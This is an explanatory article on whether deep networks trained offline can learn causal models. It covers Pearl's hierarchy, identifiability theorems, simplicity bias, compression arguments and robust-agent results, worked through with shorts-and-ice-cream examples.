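# Why deep learning might be weak at causal modelling, and where its errors would then fall

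## What does it mean for a learning system to model causes?

Deep learning is a family of methods for training artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly shows the network examples and adjusts the weights slightly until the network's outputs are close to the recorded answers. The examples may be photographs with labels, logs of what a human driver did, or text in which the next word serves as the answer. In each case the network learns to predict part of a record, and it can predict one thing from another that tends to occur with it, even if neither causes the other.

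A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it can predict what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses umbrellas to show how this differs from knowing a correlation. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

Since the mid-2010s, a number of researchers have argued that deep learning acquires causal models poorly. They usually add that this weakness affects which tasks such systems get wrong, and that these are often tasks people manage with heuristics (simple rules of judgement that use little of the available information). The weakness and the errors can occur separately. A network with a bad causal model may rarely err if its users only want predictions under familiar conditions. A network may also fail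 for reasons unrelated to causation, such as too little data.

The claim concerns networks that learn from a fixed record, without acting and seeing the results. This is called offline learning. Image classifiers mostly learn this way, as do agents that copy demonstrations and language models in their first and largest stage of training. Developers then usually fine-tune a language model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and often add reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out answers or actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that score well. The argument applies to reinforcement learning only with qualifications, because there the system does act and learn from the results.

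### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The usual vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Questions of seeing ask what one observation implies about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions of doing ask what follows from an action, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Questions of imagining, or counterfactuals, ask how a past case would have gone under a different choice, such as whether a headache would have stopped without the aspirin.

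Information from a lower level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Old sales figures may include days when the price was high, but something made it high, perhaps a shortage that pushed up prices everywhere. Customers may behave quite differently if the price suddenly doubles in a normal week. A controlled experiment would settle the pricing question. But even an experiment cannot settle a counterfactual question, such as what would have happened to the patients who received a drug if they had not received it, because nobody can run the same week again without the drug.

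In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to hold. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y under an intervention, meaning that someone sets X from outside.

Calculating the effects of an intervention requires a causal graph, a diagram in which variables are points and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable takes its value from a function of its direct causes and some unexplained noise. Schölkopf and colleagues write this as an assignment, X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i are the direct causes (the "parents") and U_i is the noise. A hard intervention replaces one assignment with a constant, which cuts every arrow leading into that variable. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise but still lets the variable vary. In both cases the other assignments stay the same, and one calculates how the change affects the variables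 downstream.

The standard problem is the confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. Across Europe, the number of storks predicts the human birth rate reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, data on these two variables alone fit all three causal graphs equally well. Data from more countries and years would make the estimated correlation more precise but would not help choose between the graphs. The graph is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available data and stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

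### Shorts and ice cream

In this example with invented numbers, Z stands for sun, X for wearing shorts and Y for buying ice cream, and each is 1 or 0 on a given day. Sun makes people more likely to wear shorts and to buy ice cream, but wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream, so the graph is X ← Z → Y. Half of all days are sunny. On sunny days a person buys ice cream with probability 0.9 and wears shorts with probability 0.8. On dull days these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.1.

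Now train a network on a long record of clothing and purchases with no weather in it. Shorts turn up on 45% of days (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), and 40 of those 45 points come from sunny days, so a day with shorts is sunny with probability 0.89. It follows that

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.25 ≈ 0.83.

A day without shorts is sunny with probability only 0.18, and the same sum gives P(Y=1 | X=0) ≈ 0.37.

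The network will learn these two numbers if the record is long enough. The usual training rule, empirical risk minimisation, picks the function f with the lowest average error on the collected data, (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i), where L measures how far each prediction misses. Under the common error measures, the best available f is the conditional probability. The two numbers are excellent predictions. If someone in shorts walks past on a new day in the same town, 0.83 is the right probability for an observer who cannot see the sky.

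Suppose an ice-cream seller looks at 0.83 and 0.37 and decides to hand out free shorts, which everyone obligingly wears. This is do(X=1). Free shorts do not bring out the sun, so half the days remain dull, and

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575.

A ban on shorts, do(X=0), gives 0.575 as well. The seller was counting on a gain of 46 percentage points and gets none.

For a graph like this one, with the confounder on record, the general recipe is the adjustment formula:

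P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

The sum for observation, Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X), differs from the sum for intervention only in its weights, because seeing people in shorts should raise our estimate of the odds of sun, while making them wear shorts should not change it. Pearl grants that deep learning is good at estimating the quantities inside such a formula. But the network does not get the formula itself from the data, because it comes from the causal graph, and in the seller's case the data also lack Z.

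Schölkopf and colleagues give a commercial example of the same mistake, in which a web shop recommends a laptop to a customer who is looking at a laptop rucksack. Each purchase provides exactly as much information about the other, but people buy the rucksack because they already own the laptop. The direction of causation matters here because a recommendation is an attempt to change what someone does.

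An intervention is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. The weather can cause another kind without an intervention. For example, the trained network might be moved to a town where only a tenth of days are sunny, but people react to sun and cloud as before.

| Share of sunny days | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=0) | P(Y=1 given do(X)), either value of X |
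|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.575 |
| One tenth | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.315 |

The network goes on predicting 0.83 for people in shorts when the true figure has dropped to 0.56. The link from sun to ice cream has not changed, and a model built on it would have needed only the new share of sunny days to be right again. Shorts were a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data without being what makes the answer true. Causal confusion is the name for a trained system's reliance on a cue of this kind. (Whether a much larger and more varied record would cure it is the central dispute about scaling.)

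The example also has a counterfactual level. If a woman wore shorts and bought an ice cream on a particular sunny day, she would certainly still have bought it had she worn trousers, because shorts do not enter into the assignment for Y. If the day had been dull, the probability that she would still have bought it depends on how many people would buy on both sunny and dull days. It is 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28, if everyone who buys on dull days would also buy on sunny ones, and 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, if the overlap is as small as the figures allow. The graph and all the probabilities together do not determine where in that range the probability lies. That requires the functions behind the arrows, which are unknown in most sciences.

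### Knowing, reasoning and discovering

People who disagree about whether neural networks understand causation often have different abilities in mind, and they then mistake evidence about one ability for evidence about another.

One ability is knowing causal facts, such as that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer or that the moon causes tides. A language model can learn these from text, as most people do. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) separates such general relations from causes in a particular situation, such as whether long-term smoking caused this patient's cancer. Knowing that smoking raises the risk helps answer that question but doesn't settle it, because the patient may have had other exposures.

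Reasoning from a given causal graph is a different task. The solver is given the arrows and the probabilities, and has to calculate the 0.575 or make related inferences such as explaining away (when an effect has two possible causes, learning that one is present makes the other less likely). This only requires following rules, so a solver with no knowledge of the world could do it with the variables labelled X, Y and Z.

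Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, criticise early tests of everyday causality for mixing up these two abilities, because a model could answer from familiar phrases without reasoning. Formal tests also have trouble separating them. Clarke and colleagues examined CLADDER, a widely used program that generates yes-or-no questions, each of which states a graph and some probabilities. Current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on it, but many of its questions about the effect of an action can be answered correctly by comparing two of the stated probabilities. When the researchers deleted the background conditions and the graph, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It should have fallen further if the models were using the graph. In the shorts example, the same method of comparing two probabilities, 0.83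 and 0.37, produces the seller's mistake.

The third ability is discovery, working out the graph from data or by experiment. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes a physician who sees that a drug, recovery and patients' age are correlated and has to find out whether the drug works or age drives both. Records can rule out some graphs. If the shorts record had included the weather, an analyst would have found that shorts and ice cream are unrelated when sunny and dull days are looked at separately. Under standard assumptions, that rules out a direct arrow between them. It does not rule out the graph X → Z → Y, in which wearing shorts causes sunny weather and sunny weather increases ice cream sales. Under that graph the free shorts would have worked, with P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) at 0.83. People reject the graph because of background knowledge about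 weather that is not in the record. An experiment does not need that knowledge. The analyst could hand out shorts on randomly chosen days, forbid them on the others, and compare sales.

Causal facts can help with discovery, which is one reason researchers now use language models to propose or prune graphs. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) objects that language models are trained to learn patterns in text, and that once a model's suggestions are in a graph, it is hard to tell which parts rest on the data and which on the text. *Why LLMs Fail* makes the much stronger claim to have proved that fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt leave a language model of any size with a bounded ability to tell apart graphs that generate similar data. Even if the proof holds, it applies only to discovery, and a model with this limit could still know thousands of causal facts and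 do the adjustment sum correctly.

### Who made the claim prominent

The claim spread while deep learning was having its first big successes in object recognition and video games. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, contrasted recognising patterns with building causal models that explain what one sees, and argued that human learning is mainly model building. Their evidence included a captioning network that often named the key objects in a photograph correctly but missed the physical forces, the people's mental states, or the causes of events. They did not think this limitation was permanent, and they noted that machine learners were already better than people at combing through financial or weather data.

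Pearl wrote more categorically in January 2018 that a system which optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside it, remains at the level of seeing, however sophisticated the property. The same month, Marcus (2018) included causation in a list of ten concerns in *Deep Learning*. Height and vocabulary, for example, are correlated across a population because children grow while they learn words. A network easily learns this correlation but has no built-in way to represent what causes it. Marcus expected deep learning to do best in stable worlds such as the board game Go, whose rules never vary, and worse in politics and economics. He cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from search queries and did well at first but missed the 2013 peak.

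Schölkopf and colleagues gave the fullest technical version of the argument in 2021. They observed that machine learning tends to discard information that animals rely on, such as interventions, changes of setting and the order of events. They also pointed out a difficulty that is missing from the shorts example. Most theories of causal inference start from a list of variables, but a network that receives raw pixels must first learn variables such as shorts and sun.

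The papers from 2016 and 2018 came out before anyone had trained a network on a large share of the world's written text, including textbooks on causal inference. When Pearl wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered, he was describing the machines of January 2018.

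## Why might learning to predict fail to teach causes?

Suppose a record contains only the values of two variables, X and Y. Each is 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest, and they agree in 80% of cases. Both are therefore 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in another 40%, and the two kinds of mismatch make up 10% each.

X may cause Y. In that case a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and takes the opposite value otherwise. Or Y may cause X, by the same rule in reverse. Both accounts produce exactly the same four percentages, so a longer record cannot favour either. They differ over what happens when someone sets X to 1. If X causes Y, then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8. If Y causes X, the coin still decides Y and the probability is 0.5. (It is also 0.5 if a hidden common cause drives both variables and neither affects the other.)

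The record does narrow the answer a little. In half of the cases X is already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and Y is 1 in four-fifths of them. That contributes 0.4 to the probability. In the other half X is 0, and nobody saw what Y would have been if X had been 1. Y might have been 1 in all of those cases or in none, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. More data would estimate those two limits more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

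The effect of X on Y cannot be identified here, even with better prediction. If X and Y always agreed, a network could predict each from the other without error, but setting X to 1 would make Y equal 1 every time if X is the cause, and only half the time if Y is.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this gap is the general rule. The true causal model, M*, is the complete set of assignments together with the probabilities of the noise. A level of Pearl's hierarchy "collapses" into a lower one if every model that agrees with M* on all the lower-level questions also agrees with it on all the higher-level ones. If doing collapsed into seeing, any causal model that fitted the observed data would give the right effect of every action.

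According to the theorem, the causal models in which any level collapses form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. The main assumptions are that the variables take finitely many values and that causation does not run in loops.

Real systems might belong to the exceptional set, since their mechanisms are not drawn at random. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar result using a topological notion of size. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (negligibly small) set of models. Bareinboim and colleagues show that predictions about actions have no such exceptions, because observational data alone never determine all the effects of actions, whatever the true model is. Exceptions occur only in the step from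 actions to counterfactuals, where the effects of actions can determine all counterfactuals in special cases such as deterministic relationships.

The proof for actions constructs a rival to the true model. Suppose that some variables in the true model affect others. In the rival model, a single hidden variable sets all the observed ones at once, with probabilities chosen to produce the same data as the true model. No observed variable affects any other in the rival model, so intervening on one leaves the rest unchanged.

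If no variable in the true model affects another, the rival needs an effect that the record does not show. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a medical treatment and two fair coins tossed for each patient. In the true model, one coin decides who gets the treatment, the other decides who recovers, and the treatment has no effect. In the rival, patients get the treatment when their two coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, or if they are treated and the coins are tails then heads. Patients with tails then heads are never treated, because their coins don't match, so the record never shows the treatment working. Under both models, a quarter of patients fall into each combination of treatment and recovery, so treatment and recovery seem unrelated. If a doctor treated everyone, half would recover under the true model and three-quarters under the rival.

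Records can also mislead about a treatment's effect. The same chapter describes an invented hospital in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients all survive with the drug, and 70% would survive without it. The drug kills all the other patients, 30% of whom would survive without it. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, so 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. A network trained on the records would learn these figures and predict survival well. But if the hospital treated everyone because of them, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if it treated nobody and about 44% under the doctors' existing practice.

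Recording more variables helps only sometimes. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X causes Z and Z causes Y with the reverse chain, in which Y causes Z and Z causes X. The two chains can generate identical data, in which X and Y are unrelated once Z is known. If each link passes on the wrong value 10% of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second.

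To draw causal conclusions from records, people rely on an assumption that the records do not supply. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) includes the need for such assumptions in its description of the field. Some are quite mild. Faithfulness, for instance, is the assumption that no two effects cancel exactly, so variables that look unrelated have no causal connection. This is often enough to recover parts of a causal graph, though in the two-variable example it leaves the direction open.

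### Why a larger network does not escape the theorem

Neural networks are universal approximators, which means that with enough units they can approximate a very wide range of functions as closely as one likes. This does not imply that a large enough network, trained on data from a causal system, would become a copy of that system.

In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) defined a neural causal model as an ordinary causal model whose assignment functions are neural networks and whose noise is uniform between 0 and 1. They proved that every causal model with finitely many values and no loops can be matched by a neural causal model that gives the same answers at all three levels of the hierarchy, so networks can express the right causal model. But they also proved that the hierarchy theorem holds for neural causal models. Fitting the record therefore does not select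 the right network, because other networks fit it just as well and give different answers about interventions.

In the two-variable example, one set of weights makes Y copy X and another makes X copy Y. Both fit the data as well as possible, and gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, can reach either. Adding layers does not change this.

Xia and colleagues show how to build a network that is consistent with a given causal diagram. Their algorithm checks whether the diagram and the data together determine an effect and, if so, estimates it. With a diagram in which X causes Y and there is no hidden common cause, the answer is 0.8. If the diagram also allows a hidden common cause, the answer can again be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, and the algorithm should report that the data do not determine it.

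These theorems concern what observational data can guarantee. A trained network could still learn the right causal model, but something other than its fit to those data would have to explain why, such as the design of the network, the biases of the training algorithm, a different kind of data, or luck. Most networks in use are also not neural causal models. An image classifier, for example, computes a likely label from pixels and has no separate function for each variable that an engineer could replace with a constant.

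### An argument about scaling

In 2022, AI safety researchers used similar ideas to argue that scaling might have a built-in flaw. By scaling they meant training ever larger networks on ever more data with the same basic method. Their argument depends on four premises about how developers build and use such systems.

- **Unobserved causes.** The record leaves out some of what determines the answer. A shop's log omits the weather, and a written passage omits most of what its author could see. The network then gains accuracy from any cue that goes with the missing cause.
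- **Average-error training.** Developers use empirical risk minimisation, so the network learns whatever predicts best across the whole collection, whether or not it is a cause.
- **A fixed data set.** Learning is offline, so the network has no direct way to check whether a cue is a cause.
- **Later use for decisions.** People use the finished system to recommend, plan or act, and its actions create situations that were absent from the record.

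The system will therefore rely on some cues that fail in use, and more data of the same kind will not prevent this.

The researchers illustrated it with shorts and ice cream, where the network's predictions go wrong in a town with different weather. Including data from the town where the network will be used may not fix this. Suppose half of the recorded days come from a town where 50% of days are sunny, and the rest from a town where 10% are. With the probabilities used earlier, the best single prediction for someone in shorts is 0.75. The correct figures are 0.83 in the sunnier town and 0.56 in the duller one, so the network is wrong in both, and it would be equally wrong with twice as much data from each.

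The published version of this argument contains a mistake. It gives the network's prediction as

P(Y=1 | X=1) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=1, z) P(z),

but the weights P(z) belong in the sum for intervention, and a conditional probability needs P(z | X=1). The conclusion survives the correction. If s is the share of sunny days, Bayes' rule gives

P(Z=1 | X=1) = 0.8s / (0.8s + 0.1(1 − s)),

which also changes with s. No single prediction is right for every climate.

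Labelling each day with its town would fix the predictions, since the network could then learn 0.83 for one town and 0.56 for the other. The labels would not help the ice-cream seller, because giving away shorts sells no extra ice cream in either town. The argument therefore covers two failures, wrong predictions under new conditions and wrong advice about actions, and fixing the predictions may not improve the advice.

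Simple arithmetic shows that when a cause is hidden and a network is trained on average error, its predictions depend on the mix of conditions in the data. The hierarchy theorem implies that a fixed record cannot in general reveal the effects of actions. Two other claims are conjectures. One is that very large networks pick up enough misleading cues to matter in practice, and the other is that their own actions will change conditions faster than retraining can keep up. The researchers were least sure whether fine-tuning could correct or override misleading cues once a network had learned them.

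### The pull of simple cues

In the shorts example, the true cause is missing from the data. Often, though, the data include both the true cause and a shortcut that predicts nearly as well. A network could use either, and which one it uses depends partly on the training algorithm. Gradient descent tends to find simple functions, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses swans and bears to illustrate the problem. A classifier that uses only colour gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears. One that uses shape could get nearly all the pictures right, but it needs a more complicated rule.

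To study this, they built data sets in which they could measure how complex each cue was. A cue was simple if one straight boundary separated the two classes, and complex if the classes alternated in several bands along a line, so that the boundary needed several pieces. They also made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class.

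They then shuffled one cue at a time among the test examples to find out what the trained networks used. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicle photographs hardly changed it. The networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs, although these predicted the label perfectly. In some of the artificial data sets, the networks relied on a noisy simple cue that could yield at most 95% accuracy, even though the complex cues could yield 100%. Training several networks and combining their answers did not fix this, and neither did adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples.

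Shah and colleagues proved the bias only for networks with one hidden layer on a stylised data set, and showed it by experiment for other designs. They "conjecture" that it explains failures on real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias rigorously and established it more thoroughly, again for one hidden layer.

Simplicity bias produces causal confusion when a shortcut is simpler than the real cause, but helps prevent it when the real cause is simpler. In the stacked pictures, neither the digit nor the vehicle is a better candidate for the cause of the label, so preferring the simpler one isn't the same as preferring a false cause.

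A small linear model makes the competition easy to see. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a core cue that always matches the label and a spurious cue that matches it with probability α. The strengths β_c and β_s say how large the numbers are with which the core and the spurious cue enter the model. Gradient descent favours the spurious cue when

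β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The left side is the strength of the spurious cue, reduced to account for the cases where the cue is wrong. If the spurious cue matches the label 95% of the time, it outweighs the core cue once it is about 1.1 times as strong. At 80% it has to be about 1.7 times as strong, and at 50% it never outweighs the core cue.

The inequality comes from the first step of training. If both weights start at zero, that step increases each in proportion to how strongly its cue goes with the label, which is β_c for the core cue and β_s(2α − 1) for the spurious one. With squared error, training this linear model for long enough would move all the weight to the core cue, because only that cue is always right. But a large network that learns the spurious cue first may then memorise the examples where that cue is wrong instead of learning the core cue.

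The bias also varies with the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns different cues at a more even pace. The test images were handwritten digits with an added pixel that gave a misleading clue to the label. Ordinary gradient descent favours the dominant cue, so it did better when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to dominate.

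A network can also be trained to find more cues. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network, finds the directions in its weights that matter most, and trains again with those directions blocked. Repeating this uncovered complex cues in a case of extreme simplicity bias, which is good evidence that ordinary training had missed cues that the network could represent. But finding more predictive cues does not show which of them is the cause, so the identifiability problem remains.

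### Causes written down in text

Critics of the scaling argument pointed out that a language model's training data are full of statements about causes. Some are particular (tiny organisms cause mould) and others are general (correlation is not causation, causes come before their effects). A network that predicts such text well has to absorb some of this knowledge. The critics added that people also get much of their causal knowledge from reading.

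This is a serious objection, and the hierarchy theorem does not answer it. The data in the theorem are values of variables, such as who took a drug and who survived. A sentence stating that the drug works is another kind of evidence, because its author may have run an experiment or known the mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an old saying among causal researchers, "no causes-in, no causes-out", but text does contain causal claims, most directly in reports of experiments. The theorem does not rule out a network learning that shorts do not cause ice cream sales if thousands of its training documents make this obvious.

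The researchers who proposed the argument conceded that language models would probably learn to imitate discussions of causes, and that this would take some causal reasoning. They doubted that the models would do it robustly with a reasonable amount of scaling. They also distinguished what a model writes from how it computes its answers. A model might correctly explain why handing out shorts is pointless and still, when ranking customers for an offer, rely on shorts in a way that misleads whoever acts on the ranking. A network can learn from text about causes how to avoid this mistake, but training to reduce average error does not require it to apply that knowledge in every task.

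Both sides also appealed to human learning. Defenders of the argument noted that infants constantly experiment, by dropping things and testing what their parents will allow, and that a model trained offline cannot. Critics replied that dropping things teaches basic physics but little about statistical relationships among three or more variables, which people often misread without training. That reply weakens the comparison with infants, but it doesn't settle whether a model can learn by reading what it would otherwise have to learn by acting.

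At the time, the critics pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could solve mathematical word problems without being fine-tuned for them. Their opponents thought its errors were different in kind from human errors. Models have since improved greatly, so GPT-3's results can no longer settle the question.

### Would better compression discard false causes?

Another reply is based on the idea that learning is a kind of compression. A network that predicts its data well has, in effect, found a shorter way to describe them. False causes are shallow patterns that each fit a few cases, while one causal model of weather accounts for shorts, ice cream, sunscreen and much else. On this view, as networks grow and compress more data, keeping the false causes should make the description longer overall, so they should drop out.

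Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, provide a theory that bears directly on this. They treat a learner as choosing the predictor p with the lowest total cost

L(p) + N × D(p).

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed because its predictions are imperfect. Description length matters most when there are few examples, which favours simple predictors, but accuracy matters most when there are many.

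They compare three ways to classify an animal in a photograph. One uses the background, such as water. A robust predictor uses the animal's own features. The most accurate predictor, which they call Bayes-optimal, also works out from small details which environment the picture comes from, and then exploits the correlations that hold there. With some invented costs, the competition looks like this:

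| Predictor | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per example | Cheapest when the number of examples is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 | 0.11 | below 9,000 |
| Animal's features | 1,000 | 0.01 | between 9,000 and 2 million |
| Features and environment | 21,000 | 0 | above 2 million |

With more data, a network first stops using the crude shortcut, as the compression reply predicts. Past a second threshold, it comes to rely on details of the training environments and may fail in a new one. Marty and colleagues therefore expect networks to be robust only at data sizes between the two thresholds. They tested this on images of coloured digits. The shape determined the label, and the colour was an easy but unreliable cue. A small watermark, taken from a large set of patterns, identified the environment for any network that memorised the patterns. They report that the networks switched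 between cues as the theory predicts. However, the theory treats networks as ideal compressors, and the images were partly artificial. It is also unknown where the two thresholds would lie for a language model's training text.

Compression also needs one causal direction to have a shorter description than the other. In the two-variable example the descriptions are equally long, since each direction takes one number for the coin and one for the copying. Elsewhere one direction may be shorter, but choosing it for that reason assumes that nature's mechanisms tend to be simple. That assumption may well be reasonable, and the hierarchy theorem shows that an assumption of this sort is necessary.

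A more modest version of the reply is that a large network will learn both the causal model and the misleading correlations, because each reduces error somewhere. A careful person does much the same when they infer from people wearing shorts that the day is warm, while knowing that wearing shorts doesn't warm the day. This is plausible, but it moves the problem to deployment, where the network has to use the causal model for questions about actions and the correlations for forecasts.

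### Reconstructing the hidden cause from context

The scaling argument also assumes that a cause missing from the record stays hidden from the network. Critics objected that deep networks construct their own variables. If the shop's log includes sunscreen and sunglasses, a network can estimate the sunshine internally even if nobody recorded it, and a language model can often infer from a passage's style what kind of website it came from. The critics are right that "never" is too strong in the original claim that, without labels for each environment, training on average error can never avoid causal confusion. If the other entries in the log revealed the weather perfectly, shorts would add no information, so training would not push the network to use them.

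Imperfect clues help less than one might expect. Suppose the log contains one sign of the weather, such as whether sunscreen sold well, and that it is right 90% of the time on sunny and dull days alike. Half the days are sunny, as in the original example. The best predictions become:

| Sign of the weather | P(Y=1) with shorts | P(Y=1) without shorts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to sun | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
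| Points to cloud | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

With the sign, the average difference falls from 46 percentage points to about 25, but the true effect of shorts is still zero. Wearing shorts remains informative because the sign is sometimes wrong. Several independent signs would shrink the difference further, and a very large and varied record may contain many of them. This is probably the best reason to expect scale to help with confounding.

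Defenders of the scaling argument answered that a network trained on a fixed record may infer candidate hidden variables but cannot identify the correct ones without environment labels or data from interventions. The same internal "sunshine" variable would also fit the graph X → Z → Y, under which giving away shorts would have worked. One critic had cited Gregor Mendel, who inferred in the nineteenth century that hereditary factors exist, though he could not observe them. The defenders replied that this discovery had required interventions, and Mendel did choose which pea plants to cross.

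## Must a system that copes with new conditions have learned causes?

The hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can get from recorded data. A separate question is whether a system that already performs well when conditions change must have learned a causal model. Such a model would certainly help, but a network might manage without one by generalising in some other way, such as through a bias towards smooth functions.

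Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that other habits are not enough if the range of new conditions is wide. In their setting, an agent makes one decision in an environment whose variables form a causal graph. A utility function scores the decision, given the state of the environment. The agent may observe some of the variables, and its policy is the rule that turns those observations into a decision. Regret, written δ, is the average utility that the agent loses by not following the best policy:

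δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

Labelling a photograph fits this description, with the label as the decision and a utility of 1 for a correct answer.

Richens and Everitt model new conditions as local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f depends on no other variable. Examples include putting everyone in shorts and adding five degrees to the temperature. The rule "only people who have bought an ice cream wear shorts" is not local, because it makes wearing shorts depend on buying ice cream. If shorts caused ice cream sales, the rule would create a causal loop, so one would already have to know the causal graph to tell whether the rule made sense. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, which pick one of several local interventions at random with fixed probabilities. The agent receives a description of the shift but cannot practise under it.

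They make two main assumptions. The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, and no single policy is best under every distribution of those variables. Without the second assumption, an agent could cope with every shift while knowing nothing about the environment. They then prove three theorems:

1. If an agent's policies are optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, those policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility.
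2. If its regret is at most δ under all these shifts, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The error in each probability grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.
3. A causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the best policy under any soft intervention, for any utility function on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

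The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, as in the hierarchy theorem. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies but never its average, in a task where only the average matters.

### Reading causes from switching points

The proof gradually changes the conditions until the best decision switches. In the shorts example, suppose a program bets on whether the next passer-by will buy an ice cream, and scores 1 if it is right. Everybody in town now wears free shorts. The ice-cream van's freezer works on a share q of days, chosen at random, and on the other days nobody can buy ice cream. The program knows q but not whether the freezer is working today.

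The probability of a purchase is q × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), or 0.575q. Betting on a purchase is best when this exceeds 0.5, or when q is above about 0.87. An observer who knows nothing about the town could vary q, see where the program's bet switches, and divide 0.5 by 0.87 to recover 0.575. Putting everyone in trousers gives the same switching point, so the observer can conclude that shorts do not affect purchases.

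Richens and Everitt apply this method throughout the graph. The observer has to know the utility function and the list of variables, but not how the variables affect one another. The observer starts with the variables that affect the utility directly, then finds their causes, then the causes of those. To find what causes a given variable, the observer fixes the others from outside and changes them one at a time. Any that makes a difference is a direct cause.

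If the program confuses observing with intervening and uses 0.83 where it should use 0.575, it will switch its bet at q ≈ 0.60 instead of 0.87.

| Share of days the freezer works | True probability of a purchase | Program's estimate | Accuracy lost by its bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.575 | 0.83 | none |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.58 | about 20 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.41 | none |

The program has the wrong causal model in all three rows but loses only in the middle one, where the error changes its bet. In a town with a reliable freezer, the program's owner might never notice the mistake. A ban on shorts would expose it, because the program would then bet against a purchase and be right 42.5% of the time instead of a possible 57.5%.

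The second theorem implies that this happens in general. If a system's behaviour encodes a causal model that is wrong by more than the permitted error, its regret must exceed δ under at least one shift in the set. The theorem does not show which shift that is or how often such shifts occur in practice, so a system with a badly wrong causal model could work well for years.

### What the result asks of the training data

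Both sides of the dispute about deep learning can use these theorems. An optimist can argue that networks already adapt to many new situations, so they must have learned causes. A pessimist can reply that a fixed dataset is generally not enough to identify causes, so a network trained on one cannot be robust to all these shifts.

The pessimist's argument is valid but incomplete. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that predicts a label Y from features X, where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. To cope with changes to both variables, the classifier must know which causes the other, and as in the earlier two-variable example, more data of the same kind will not reveal this. The learning task therefore includes a causal discovery problem, even though its designers only wanted accurate labels. Unlabelled features from the new conditions can help, because a change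 in how common the disease is will also change how common its symptoms are. Richens and Everitt state that rewarding an agent for adapting does not make a causal model learnable if the training data do not identify it.

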